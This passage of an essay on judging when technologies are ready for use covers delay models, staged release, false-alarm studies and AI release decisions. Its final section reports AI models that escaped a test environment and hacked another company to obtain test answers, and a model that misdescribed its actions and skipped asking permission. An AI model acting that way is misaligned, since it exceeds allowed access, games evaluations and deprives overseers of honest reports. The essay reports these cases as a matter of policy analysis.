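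One way round this is to calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify waiting. If the harm from the delay in the example were 10, *L* would have to be above about 1,700. People may find it easier to judge whether a disaster would be at least that bad than to put an exact figure on it.

### Choices that cannot be undone

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that postponing an irreversible choice can be worthwhile if better information is expected. They were writing about the development of natural areas.

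Suppose a dam would be worth 100, and a survey next year will show whether the valley it would flood is worth 40 or 140. The two values are equally likely, so the valley is worth 90 on average, and building now looks better than never building. But if the planners wait for the survey, they can build if the valley is worth 40 and leave it alone if it is worth 140. They would then get either 100 or 140, an average of 120. Waiting is therefore worth up to 20 more than building now, even to planners who don't mind taking risks.

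The gain from waiting depends on the dam being permanent. If the planners could remove it and restore the valley at no cost, they could build now and correct the mistake later. The gain also depends on their being able to learn what the valley is worth without building anything.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modeled a technology that spreads through many sectors of the economy while society learns about its risks. They found that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, because although it offers more, it can also do more harm before anyone knows how risky it is. Firms that bear only part of the damage can't be expected to choose the right pace themselves.

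Gans (2024) argues that the case for delay depends on how people learn about a technology's harms. If they learn mainly through use, delaying the technology also delays the evidence. This favours faster adoption, especially when they can reverse it. Gans also points to the harm done by legal uncertainty, citing Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it emerged that product liability might be extended.

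These results are compatible if people follow Collingridge's advice and start where mistakes are easy to correct. A company that uses AI to draft advertisements can go back to human writers next month, having learned something in the meantime. An electricity grid operator has better reasons to wait, because its mistakes are harder to correct.

### The case against delay

The strongest recent argument against long delays is about superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that it kills everybody, launching it now increases life expectancy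 when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%.

That comparison is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then lets the risk fall by a fixed share *g* each year as safety research advances. With *k* = −ln(1 − *g*), a starting risk *p*₀, and yearly death rates *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after it, the best delay is:

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

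If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. A starting risk of 50% gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Rapid progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress makes waiting pointless, because more people die in each year of waiting than that year's research can be expected to save. The first row gives the same result as setting *q* and *r* close to zero, but here the recommendation is to accept a 50% chance that everyone dies.

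*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a related rule, to keep waiting as long as safety work improves the odds faster than other dangers shorten the time available. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

Delay also harms some people more than others. A healthy 30-year-old in a rich country can wait twenty years for a cure, but many people who are old or ill can't. Bostrom notes that if the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to put it off again.

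A pause can also backfire. If it comes too early and no harm appears, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help. Work may move to secret or military projects. Computer hardware may keep improving during the pause, so AI advances suddenly once it ends. A temporary measure can also become permanent, and the whaling moratorium and California's nuclear law have both lasted for decades.

This is a serious case, and anyone proposing a delay should be able to say what it would achieve and who would die waiting. But the most striking numbers depend on assuming an enormous benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 33%, and most technologies offer far less than 20 extra years.

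The calculation also counts only people who are alive today. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. And few people would accept a 97% chance of death for a chance at a longer life, even if the gamble raised their life expectancy. When Bostrom allows for this kind of caution, the best delays get longer, but not dramatically.

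In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush and calls such acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader predicted that people would cite its calculation to support speeding up, despite its disclaimers. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the calculation's moral standpoint as the whole truth, but that it might be one part of a better view.

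His treatment of testing is useful for many technologies besides superintelligence. In one version of the model, researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by another 20%, and a system with risk *x* fails the test with probability *x*. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. A fixed waiting period, which some people have proposed for new AI models, can't adjust to test results.

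### Release in stages

Staged release puts such a rule into practice. A few people use the technology first, and wider use depends on what happens to them.

In the earlier example, suppose the authority first runs a trial with 1% of the eventual users, which exposes a real danger half the time. If harm is proportional to the number of users, a dangerous technology caught during the trial causes a loss of 10 instead of 1,000. The expected loss from danger falls from 20 to 10.1. False alarms still add an expected loss of about 4.9, so the trial is worth roughly 5, compared with 3.9 for the pause. The first users also get the benefits early.

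All of this depends on the harm staying with the first users, as it did with heart transplants. With a virus that can spread, the trial alone could cause the full loss of 1,000.

### The SPICE balloon

In 2010 three British research councils funded SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a project on cooling the planet with reflective particles high in the atmosphere. The scientists wanted to test a delivery system by tethering a helium balloon 1 km above the ground and pumping a few dozen litres of water up a hose. The water would have come out as mist and evaporated. In *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, Stilgoe reports a strong consensus at the time that the experiment was not particularly risky.

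The main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), still required the trial to pass a review called a stage gate. Slides from the National Academies list the panel's members as an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and a representative of civil society. They met in June 2011 and considered whether the team had:

- identified the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level;
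- complied with the relevant regulations;
- planned to explain clearly what the project was and what it was for;
- described the technology's possible uses and effects, and arranged to keep reviewing them;
- found a way to learn what the public and interested groups thought.

The panel accepted the team's work on risk and regulation but wanted more on the rest. Its verdict was "pass pending", according to *The EPSRC’s Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*.

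The trial became public in September 2011, before the team had met the remaining conditions, and attracted much attention. *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* mentions a common worry that such research might distract politicians from cutting emissions. The funder postponed the trial, and in May 2012 the scientists cancelled it.

Accounts differ on why the trial was cancelled. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* reports the team's statement that EPSRC had not given the go-ahead at the stage gate. Stilgoe reports that the researchers cited concerns about intellectual property and the lack of governance for climate engineering. REF's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of university research, credits the review framework with the withdrawal. An expert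 quoted by the Science Media Centre regretted the loss of the trial but thought its failure to clear the stage gate was reason enough to postpone it.

The panel was right to consider more than the balloon trial itself. When researchers asked members of the public, almost all were willing to let the trial proceed, but very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. They were uneasy about where the experiment might lead, which a safety assessment of the hose would not have addressed. The gate's weakness was that its last three criteria had no thresholds, so the team could not know how much consultation would be enough.

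### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah's AI prescribing pilot has much more exact gates. The state can waive one of its rules for a single company for a limited time. In October 2026 it began letting an app from Nolla Health prescribe acne creams and other topical treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. The details come from the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the company's announcement, as reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

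| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | Physicians' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | 4 weeks | Two physicians approve every prescription in advance |
| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Wider use | Until the pilot ends | A physician reviews at least 10% of cases each month, and every side effect or escalation |

To move up a stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement between the app and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The app must also never have missed a "hard stop", a rule that makes it refuse a patient or refer them to a person, for example because of pregnancy or severe acne. If a severe adverse event occurs, physicians go back to approving every prescription. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the later reviews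 as more frequent and gives 5 October 2027 as the end date.

This is close to an ideal lifting condition. It has measures, thresholds, an assessor and an end date, and if the company misses a benchmark, it stays at the same stage by default.

These samples are small, though. If physicians would agree with the app only 92% of the time in the long run, they would still have nearly a one in five chance of agreeing with it in at least 95 of 100 cases. Even if none of 600 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as one in 200. That rate would be alarming for a heart drug, but it is tolerable here because the treatments are well understood and a patient with irritated skin can stop using the cream.

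Utah's earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows what a first stage can reveal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these agreed 91% of the time. The system referred the other 28% to a physician, and reviewers considered 31% of those referrals, or nearly 9% of all requests, overcautious. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, but the pilot measured unnecessary referrals as well as doubtful approvals, which few safety reviews do.

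Utah also tightened the rules as it learned. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 within each group of medicines. The state removed two drugs from the list.

The state did less well on preparedness. Its medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, and in April 2026 called for its immediate suspension. Officials continued the pilot and set up a joint working group with the board. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive only its own rules. She asks whether the Nolla app is a medical device that needs federal approval.

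### When a small trial reveals nothing

Nolla's app can prescribe clindamycin, an antibiotic cream. Heavy use of antibiotics encourages resistant bacteria, but 600 patients in one state are far too few to show whether easy prescriptions would increase resistance. If the app spread across the country, a single fault could also affect every patient with the same kind of skin, whereas a thousand dermatologists would make different mistakes. Physicians who have approved hundreds of good prescriptions in a row may start to check them less carefully. The gates measure how well the app treats each patient, so the app could pass them all while these problems grew.

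Climate engineering is a harder case. The SPICE balloon could have shown whether a hose stays up in the wind, but not whether particles in the stratosphere would disrupt the rains that farmers depend on. A larger trial wouldn't necessarily help, because the weather varies so much by itself. If the yearly average temperature naturally varies by σ, and a trial cools the planet by *d*, the number of years needed to detect the cooling is roughly:

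*n* = (2σ/*d*)²

Suppose the standard deviation of the planet's average temperature from year to year, σ, is 0.1°C. Detecting the effect of a trial that cooled the planet by 0.1°C would take about four years, but detecting a cooling of 0.01°C would take about 400. Rainfall in a single region varies even more. A trial large enough for its effect to be detected within a few years would already be changing the climate for everyone, including people who had never agreed to it.

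Release in stages also fails if the technology has become entrenched by the time a problem appears. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring that the old arrangement be kept working until the last gate. In Utah, that would mean making sure there are still enough dermatologists.

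## How often such judgements have been right

In 2001 the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published a book of case studies about early warnings. Every case was a missed hazard, so while preparing the book its editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary. Critics of precaution often say that regulators keep restricting things that turn out to be harmless, but no suitable examples emerged.

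Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner later searched systematically for false alarms. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), they collected 88 alleged cases and accepted only four as real. Hansen and Tickner updated the work for the agency in 2013 in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which kept the total at four and concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

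### How the study worked

A case had to pass two tests to count as a false alarm. First, the authorities must have suspected a risk and acted against it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Paying for more research did not count. Second, later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. The phrase comes from a scale used in climate science, where it means 67% to 95% confidence.

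The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and reports, several of them by critics of regulation. To check a case, the researchers looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and then for articles in scientific journals. When the expert bodies disagreed, the researchers usually decided that the case was not a false alarm.

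| Category | Meaning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | Acid rain | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones | 32 |
| Unregulated alarm | No authority acted | MMR vaccine and autism | 11 |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics considered one danger and left out others | Nuclear power | 7 |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one danger would increase another | Nitrites in bacon | 6 |
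| False alarm | Passed both tests | Saccharin | 4 |

Some of the exclusions are convincing. Nitrites prevent botulism but can form chemicals that cause cancer, and critics called the worry about them an unfounded scare. American officials never banned nitrites. In 1978 they told producers to use less and add a form of vitamin C, and within a year nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of those chemicals.

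The exclusion of the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine is more awkward. Large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism, but the case doesn't count because no authority withdrew it. This rule makes sense in a study of regulators, but it leaves out safe technologies that the public rejected without official action.

### The four accepted cases

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the minutes of the advisory committee's meeting record no real discussion of this. The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by that December, when officials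 suspended the programme after receiving reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people.

The second case was southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease that devastated American maize in 1970. The US Department of Agriculture expected another disaster and decided in 1971 to have more maize planted. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

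The third was saccharin. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that it does so through a mechanism that does not seem to matter in people.

The last was food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects in food. American regulators approved irradiated bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found harmful effects in animals fed irradiated food, including fewer surviving offspring. They gave no further approvals until the 1980s. A World Health Organization review in 1981 concluded that food irradiated at ordinary doses was safe to eat.

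Only food irradiation closely resembles a moratorium on a technology. Saccharin stayed on sale with a label. The response to the blight was to grow more of a crop, and the swine flu programme rushed a new vaccine to healthy people. The false alarm in 1976 was about the virus, while the judgement that the vaccine was ready for 200 million people was closer to a missed hazard.

Hansen and Tickner describe the costs of the four cases as mainly economic. They also argue that restricting irradiation cost less because factories can keep food safe through better hygiene instead. That is true in principle, but food poisoning was still costing the United States up to $5.3 billion a year by one 1993 estimate. There is no complete estimate of how much of this cost irradiation would have prevented, but the US Department of Agriculture calculated that irradiating 10% of the country's poultry would save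 up to $50 million a year.

### Cox's objection

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to measure false alarms but objected that the study labelled many highly uncertain risks "real". According to Cox, the researchers had accepted each of these as a reason to call a risk real:

- a company had contaminated its own product;
- nobody knew of an exposure too small to cause harm;
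- regulators had used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, which the study treated as true values;
- officials assumed that children would swallow contaminated soil;
- a statistical study had reported an association, which might not be causal.

Rules like these could classify a harmless substance as a real risk, which would help explain why the researchers found so few false alarms. The list of cases gives this criticism some support. For example, it includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe.

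The three researchers replied in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that reading the evidence is partly subjective and that other people might sort the cases slightly differently. They published their categories so that others could repeat the exercise, and they remain confident in the main finding because they examined so many cases.

The study's rules are biased against counting cases as false alarms, because showing that something is harmless is much harder than showing that it could be dangerous. A large number of cases reduces the effect of occasional mistakes but doesn't correct this bias. According to the chapter itself, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. By that standard hardly anything could count as a false alarm, so the four accepted cases are better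 read as a minimum.

### Recalculating the share

The headline figure is 4 out of 88, or 4.5%. But the 88 include cases in which nobody regulated anything and cases in which critics and regulators were worried about different dangers. A fairer comparison would use only the cases that turned on whether the suspected danger was real. There are 64 of these: 28 real risks, 4 false alarms and 32 that remain undecided. If *u* is the share of undecided cases that are in fact harmless, then:

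false alarm share = (4 + 32*u*) / 64

| Treatment | False alarms | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's own total | 4 | 88 | 4.5% |
| Leave out the undecided cases | 4 | 32 | 12.5% |
| No undecided case is harmless | 4 | 64 | 6% |
| Half are harmless | 20 | 64 | 31% |
| All are harmless | 36 | 64 | 56% |
| Half are harmless, and so are a quarter of the "real" risks | 27 | 64 | 42% |

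The last row shows the figures if Cox were right about seven of the 28 real risks. The higher figures may be too high, because the study's definition of a false alarm requires that the case led to regulation, and some of the undecided cases may never have done so.

The undecided cases include genetically modified organisms, despite the favourable opinions of the European Union's advisers, and mad cow disease, whose human form has killed more than 170 people in Britain. Depending on how the undecided cases are settled, false alarms could be rare among the critics' favourite examples or make up about half of them.

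### What the list leaves out

A false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that a judge wrongly stops, and neither 4.5% nor 56% measures that. Suppose regulators examine 1,000 products, 50 of them dangerous, and stop 40 of the dangerous ones and 95 of the safe ones. Their hit rate is 80% and their false alarm rate is 10%, yet 70% of the products they stopped were safe. Calculating any of these figures requires a record of every product the regulators considered, including those that caused no argument, so a list of complaints is not enough.

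Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are few compared with missed hazards. The agency's books describe many more missed hazards than false alarms, but their editors had set out to collect missed hazards.

They suggest that false alarms are rare because regulators concentrate on avoiding them, rule-making is slow, and courts and cost-benefit requirements make it hard to act on weak evidence. If so, regulators raised few false alarms because they waited for fairly strong evidence, and the record is little guide to what would happen if they acted on weaker evidence. It can't support Hansen and colleagues' conclusion that concern about false alarms is no reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle in future.

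The record is an even weaker guide to moratoria on new technologies. Most of the 88 cases involved substances or products that people already used, such as pesticides, food additives and medicines. Scientists could keep studying the users, which is how they eventually cleared saccharin. There is no such evidence for a technology that nobody uses, so the harm avoided and the benefits lost can't be measured.

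AI Impacts, a research group, keeps a list of valuable technologies that people chose not to pursue, and has estimated what some of those choices lost. It puts the loss from some countries' rejection of nuclear power at between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, plus 1,000 to 10,000 lives. Its largest estimate of lost lives is for challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. It estimates that not using them for Covid-19 alone led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. Each range spans a factor of ten, and the true uncertainty must be wider, since the answer depends on how quickly companies could have made and distributed the vaccines. Still, even the low figures are far larger than the known harm from the four accepted cases.

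### Restraint or technical failure?

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has tried to study restraint directly by collecting technologies that people could have built but didn't. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives examples ranging from nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Maas says his full list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more analysis.

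A technology can disappear for many reasons. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, not because anyone had judged sawmills premature. The essay also attributes the decline of early electric cars to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but the electric cars' heavy batteries and short range are at least as good an explanation.

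A case should count as restraint only if the technology was likely to work and the people who stopped would have been willing to build it had it been safe. Some abandoned nuclear weapons programmes probably pass this test. By the essay's count, governments considered or began between 31 and 38 such programmes and gave up most of them, and Sweden, for example, had the industry to continue. Nuclear-powered aircraft are a doubtful case because they were very expensive as well as dangerous. Project West Ford, an American plan to put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, worked in a 1963 military test, but communications satellites were already making it unnecessary.

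The list also includes American plans for weapons in space, as cases where worries about risk and treaty commitments held the government back. But the Office of Technology Assessment had also warned in 1988 that the software for such a system might fail catastrophically. If the office was right, the country gave up little defence by ending the programme, and that decision took less restraint than the list suggests.

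The essay points out that people can also make the opposite mistake of underestimating how often governments have shown restraint. Once a government has given up a technology, people can easily assume that it would never have worked and that officials knew this. They are also more likely to remember the dangerous weapons that governments built than those that were only planned.

Both mistakes are plausible, so the 160 cases can't show how often restraint was deliberate. They are even less able to show how often it was correct, because a government may stop for exactly the reasons it gives and still be wrong about the danger.

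### Could anyone have known at the time?

A judgement can turn out badly because the judges ignored the evidence or because the evidence did not exist. In the early 1970s, technology assessors developed a method for telling these cases apart. *Choosing Our Technological Futures* (Anderson, 2025) describes this method, called retrospective technology assessment. Researchers choose a technology whose effects people now know, go back to its early years, and assess it using only the information available then. They compare the result with what happened and ask whether it could have helped a government avoid the harm.

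The assessors wanted to validate and improve their tools. They needed historians to reconstruct what people had known, and some of the historians were sceptical. In his 1973 presidential address to the American Historical Association, the medievalist Lynn White questioned whether technology assessment was feasible. Vary Coates and Bernard Finn edited one book-length attempt, on the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866, which Aitken (1980) reviewed for economic historians in *A Retrospective Technology Assessment*. Retrospective assessment survived mainly as a way of writing history.

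Its main weakness is hindsight. A researcher who knows that the lack of a waste repository became a serious problem for nuclear power will notice every early document that mentions waste. An assessor in the 1950s would have had the same documents, along with hundreds of others about dangers that never materialised. In a fair test, people who don't know what happened would assess the old documents, but such people are almost impossible to find when the technology is famous.

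The method can still rule out the excuse that nobody could have foreseen a problem. Anderson asks whether an early assessment of nuclear power could have identified the lack of long-term waste storage. It could have, because a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported on waste disposal in 1957, the year the first large American nuclear power station opened. The government built the stations knowing that it needed somewhere to put the waste, so better forecasting would not have helped much.

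Saccharin is different because nobody in 1977 could have known that the cancer mechanism was specific to rats. An assessor limited to the evidence of the time would probably have supported the warning label too.

### How well experts forecast over decades

Judging readiness usually involves forecasting, and researchers have checked some large collections of old forecasts. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

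The forecasters did significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself, yet judging readiness depends on knowing the effects.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) examined 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Fewer than 50 arrived on time. If "very likely" meant a probability of 80%, about 80 should have. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, later looked into long-range forecasting and found Albright's method reasonable enough that scoring the list again would add little.

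Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50% in any other field, including health, defence and biotechnology. Computer hardware had improved at an unusually steady rate, which may have made the field easier to predict.

Kahn and Wiener's predictions were right almost half the time, much more often than a random selection from the countless things they could have predicted. But a government that held back a technology because of such a forecast would need to expect that the forecast might well be wrong, and to arrange for someone to check.

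Some readiness judgements require less forecasting than others. In 2016 the US National Academies concluded that there was too little evidence to support releasing gene drives, a judgement about what scientists knew that year. Experts can assess current knowledge much better than they can predict the next thirty years. The disadvantage is that later events can hardly prove such a judgement wrong.

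### Scoring the cases

The scores below are based on what people have learned since each verdict, not on whether the verdict was sensible at the time. The standard of proof is looser than in the 88-case study. The scores exclude disputes mainly about principle or bargaining, and verdicts too recent to score.

| Case | Verdict | Later evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1950s | Ready | About 10,000 babies born with missing limbs | Wrong |
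| Heart transplants, about 1970 | Wait | Survival rose once doctors could control rejection | Right |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Wait | The usual laboratory bacteria were very unlikely to cause an epidemic | Mostly wrong |
| New nuclear stations in California, 1976 | Wait | Still no waste repository; effects of the ban unclear | Undecidable |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | Wait | Some stocks could support hunting by 1990 | Right for some stocks |
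| Dumping radioactive waste at sea, 1983 | Wait | An expert panel found no evidence of significant harm | Probably wrong |
| Missile defence software, 1988 | Not dependable | Nobody built the system | Undecidable |
| Food irradiation in Denmark, 1989 | No, except for dried spices | Reviews found irradiated food safe to eat | Wrong on safety |
| Modified crops in the EU, 1999 | Wait | EU advisers found the crops they assessed safe | Probably wrong on safety |
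| Enhanced viruses, 2014 | Wait | Risk estimates still far apart | Undecidable |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Wait | Editing still caused unwanted DNA changes in 2026 | Right so far |
| Mitochondrial donation in Britain, 2015 | Ready | Eight healthy births by July 2025 | Right so far |
| Gene drives, 2016 | Wait | No release of a gene-drive mosquito by August 2025 | Undecidable |
| Internet voting in the US, 2018 | Wait | Experts still object; no known disaster in Estonia | Undecidable |
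| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Do not build | Nobody has built one | Undecidable |

Thirteen of the fifteen verdicts were against going ahead. Of those, two look right, four look wrong or mostly wrong, one was right for some whales and not others, and six can't be judged either way. Four out of thirteen is not a meaningful error rate, because the cases were chosen for being famous or well documented. Thalidomide is only one of many approved products that later did harm.

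A judgement that society should wait is easy to check when someone tries the technology on a small scale, as Shumway's group did with heart transplants, or when researchers can test the danger safely, as they did with recombinant DNA. It is harder to check for enhanced viruses, gene drives and mirror bacteria, because the decisive test might itself cause the disaster. The historical record is therefore thinnest for the dangers that would be hardest to reverse, and a good record of judging food additives is weak evidence that judgements about those dangers will be right.

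A wrong score doesn't show that waiting was a mistake, either. In the earlier calculation, a short pause could be worthwhile even when the chance of danger was only 2%. If judges paused 100 technologies of that kind, about 98 would turn out to be safe, and critics could cite them all as mistakes. The judges could defend themselves only if they had recorded the 2% estimate in advance, so that someone could later check whether about 2 in 100 such technologies were dangerous. None of the verdicts in the table included such an estimate.

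## When AI companies, evaluators and governments are the judges

Several times a year, AI companies judge whether their own products are ready. The largest publish the tests they intend to apply, and some publish long arguments for their conclusions, so these judgements are easier to examine than most of the older ones. Outside evaluators and governments also test some models, but in the United States the company usually makes the final decision.

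### From GPT-2 to the risk report

The precedent for holding back a language model is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had set no threshold for moving from one stage to the next, and it didn't fully control the timetable, because in August two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model. No serious harm followed, so the company's fear looks like a false alarm, though the delay did little harm.

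Companies now follow a more elaborate procedure, which starts with capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something a model might be able to do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and what the company must do if a model can do it. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, whose most dangerous rating is "critical". Staff test each new model, and if it has reached a threshold, they add safeguards, such as a filter that blocks certain requests.

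The company then has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes this argument over 186 pages for three dangers: misalignment, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. One of the eight claims in the misalignment section is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The section's conclusion depends heavily on this claim, because if it is wrong, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its other defences would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also sets its own thresholds and can change them, and the report lists changes to two of them since the previous edition.

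The last step before the decision is outside review. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, does much of this work. METR (2026) describes how it checked Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic shared scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire, let METR interview an employee, and gave it ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. METR took no payment. It drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final version.

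### Release decisions in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at breaking into software. In April 2026 the company gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* credits the model with discovering thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

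On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The defenders' head start had lasted about two months, long enough to repair a browser but probably not a hospital's old equipment. Anthropic seems to have relied on the new safeguards rather than on evidence that the defenders had finished their repairs.

OpenAI made the opposite decision in September, when internal tests led it to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was worse than its predecessor at describing its actions honestly and at asking permission before going ahead, and it sometimes turned to outside tools when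 that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted its models to be safe during development as well as after release. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

This is the best evidence that a company can rule against itself, since OpenAI gave up a finished and more capable product a few weeks before launch. But comparing the new model with the one already on sale made the fault easy to see, and a new model that was just as deceptive as the old one might have passed.

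| Decision | Who decided | Main criterion | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the full GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Hazard | Full release after nine months |
| Limit Claude Mythos Preview to defenders, April 2026 | Anthropic | Preparedness, because of a hazard | A similar model for general use in June |
| Release Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | Hazard, with safeguards | General use |
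| Cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Hazard | A successor in November |

The consent criterion doesn't appear in the table because neither company made public agreement a condition. Customers consent in a limited sense when they pay for a model, but a hospital whose software the model could attack has no similar choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) does say that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and hopes that slower progress would leave time for public debate. That is much weaker than the superintelligence statement's condition of public buy-in.

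### Who applies the thresholds at OpenAI?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached dangerous thresholds. The newspaper cited "multiple people familiar with the move" and reported that senior researchers had gone to other teams. OpenAI denied dismantling the team. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) gives both accounts and was written for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence.

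OpenAI had just announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. According to Bilge, the framework calls for a halt to development at that level. OpenAI's models had also recently escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a test. OpenAI paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks while it improved security. In mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned run of that type.

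Even if OpenAI's denial is accurate, a company can reorganise its own judges whenever it likes. Federally funded fetal research in the United States stopped when its review board expired, but an AI company that loses its safety team can keep releasing models unless an outside rule requires the team's approval. OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra the month after the newspaper's report, so someone there could still stop a model.

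### METR's verdicts on Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and mostly accepted their conclusions while criticising the arguments for them. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

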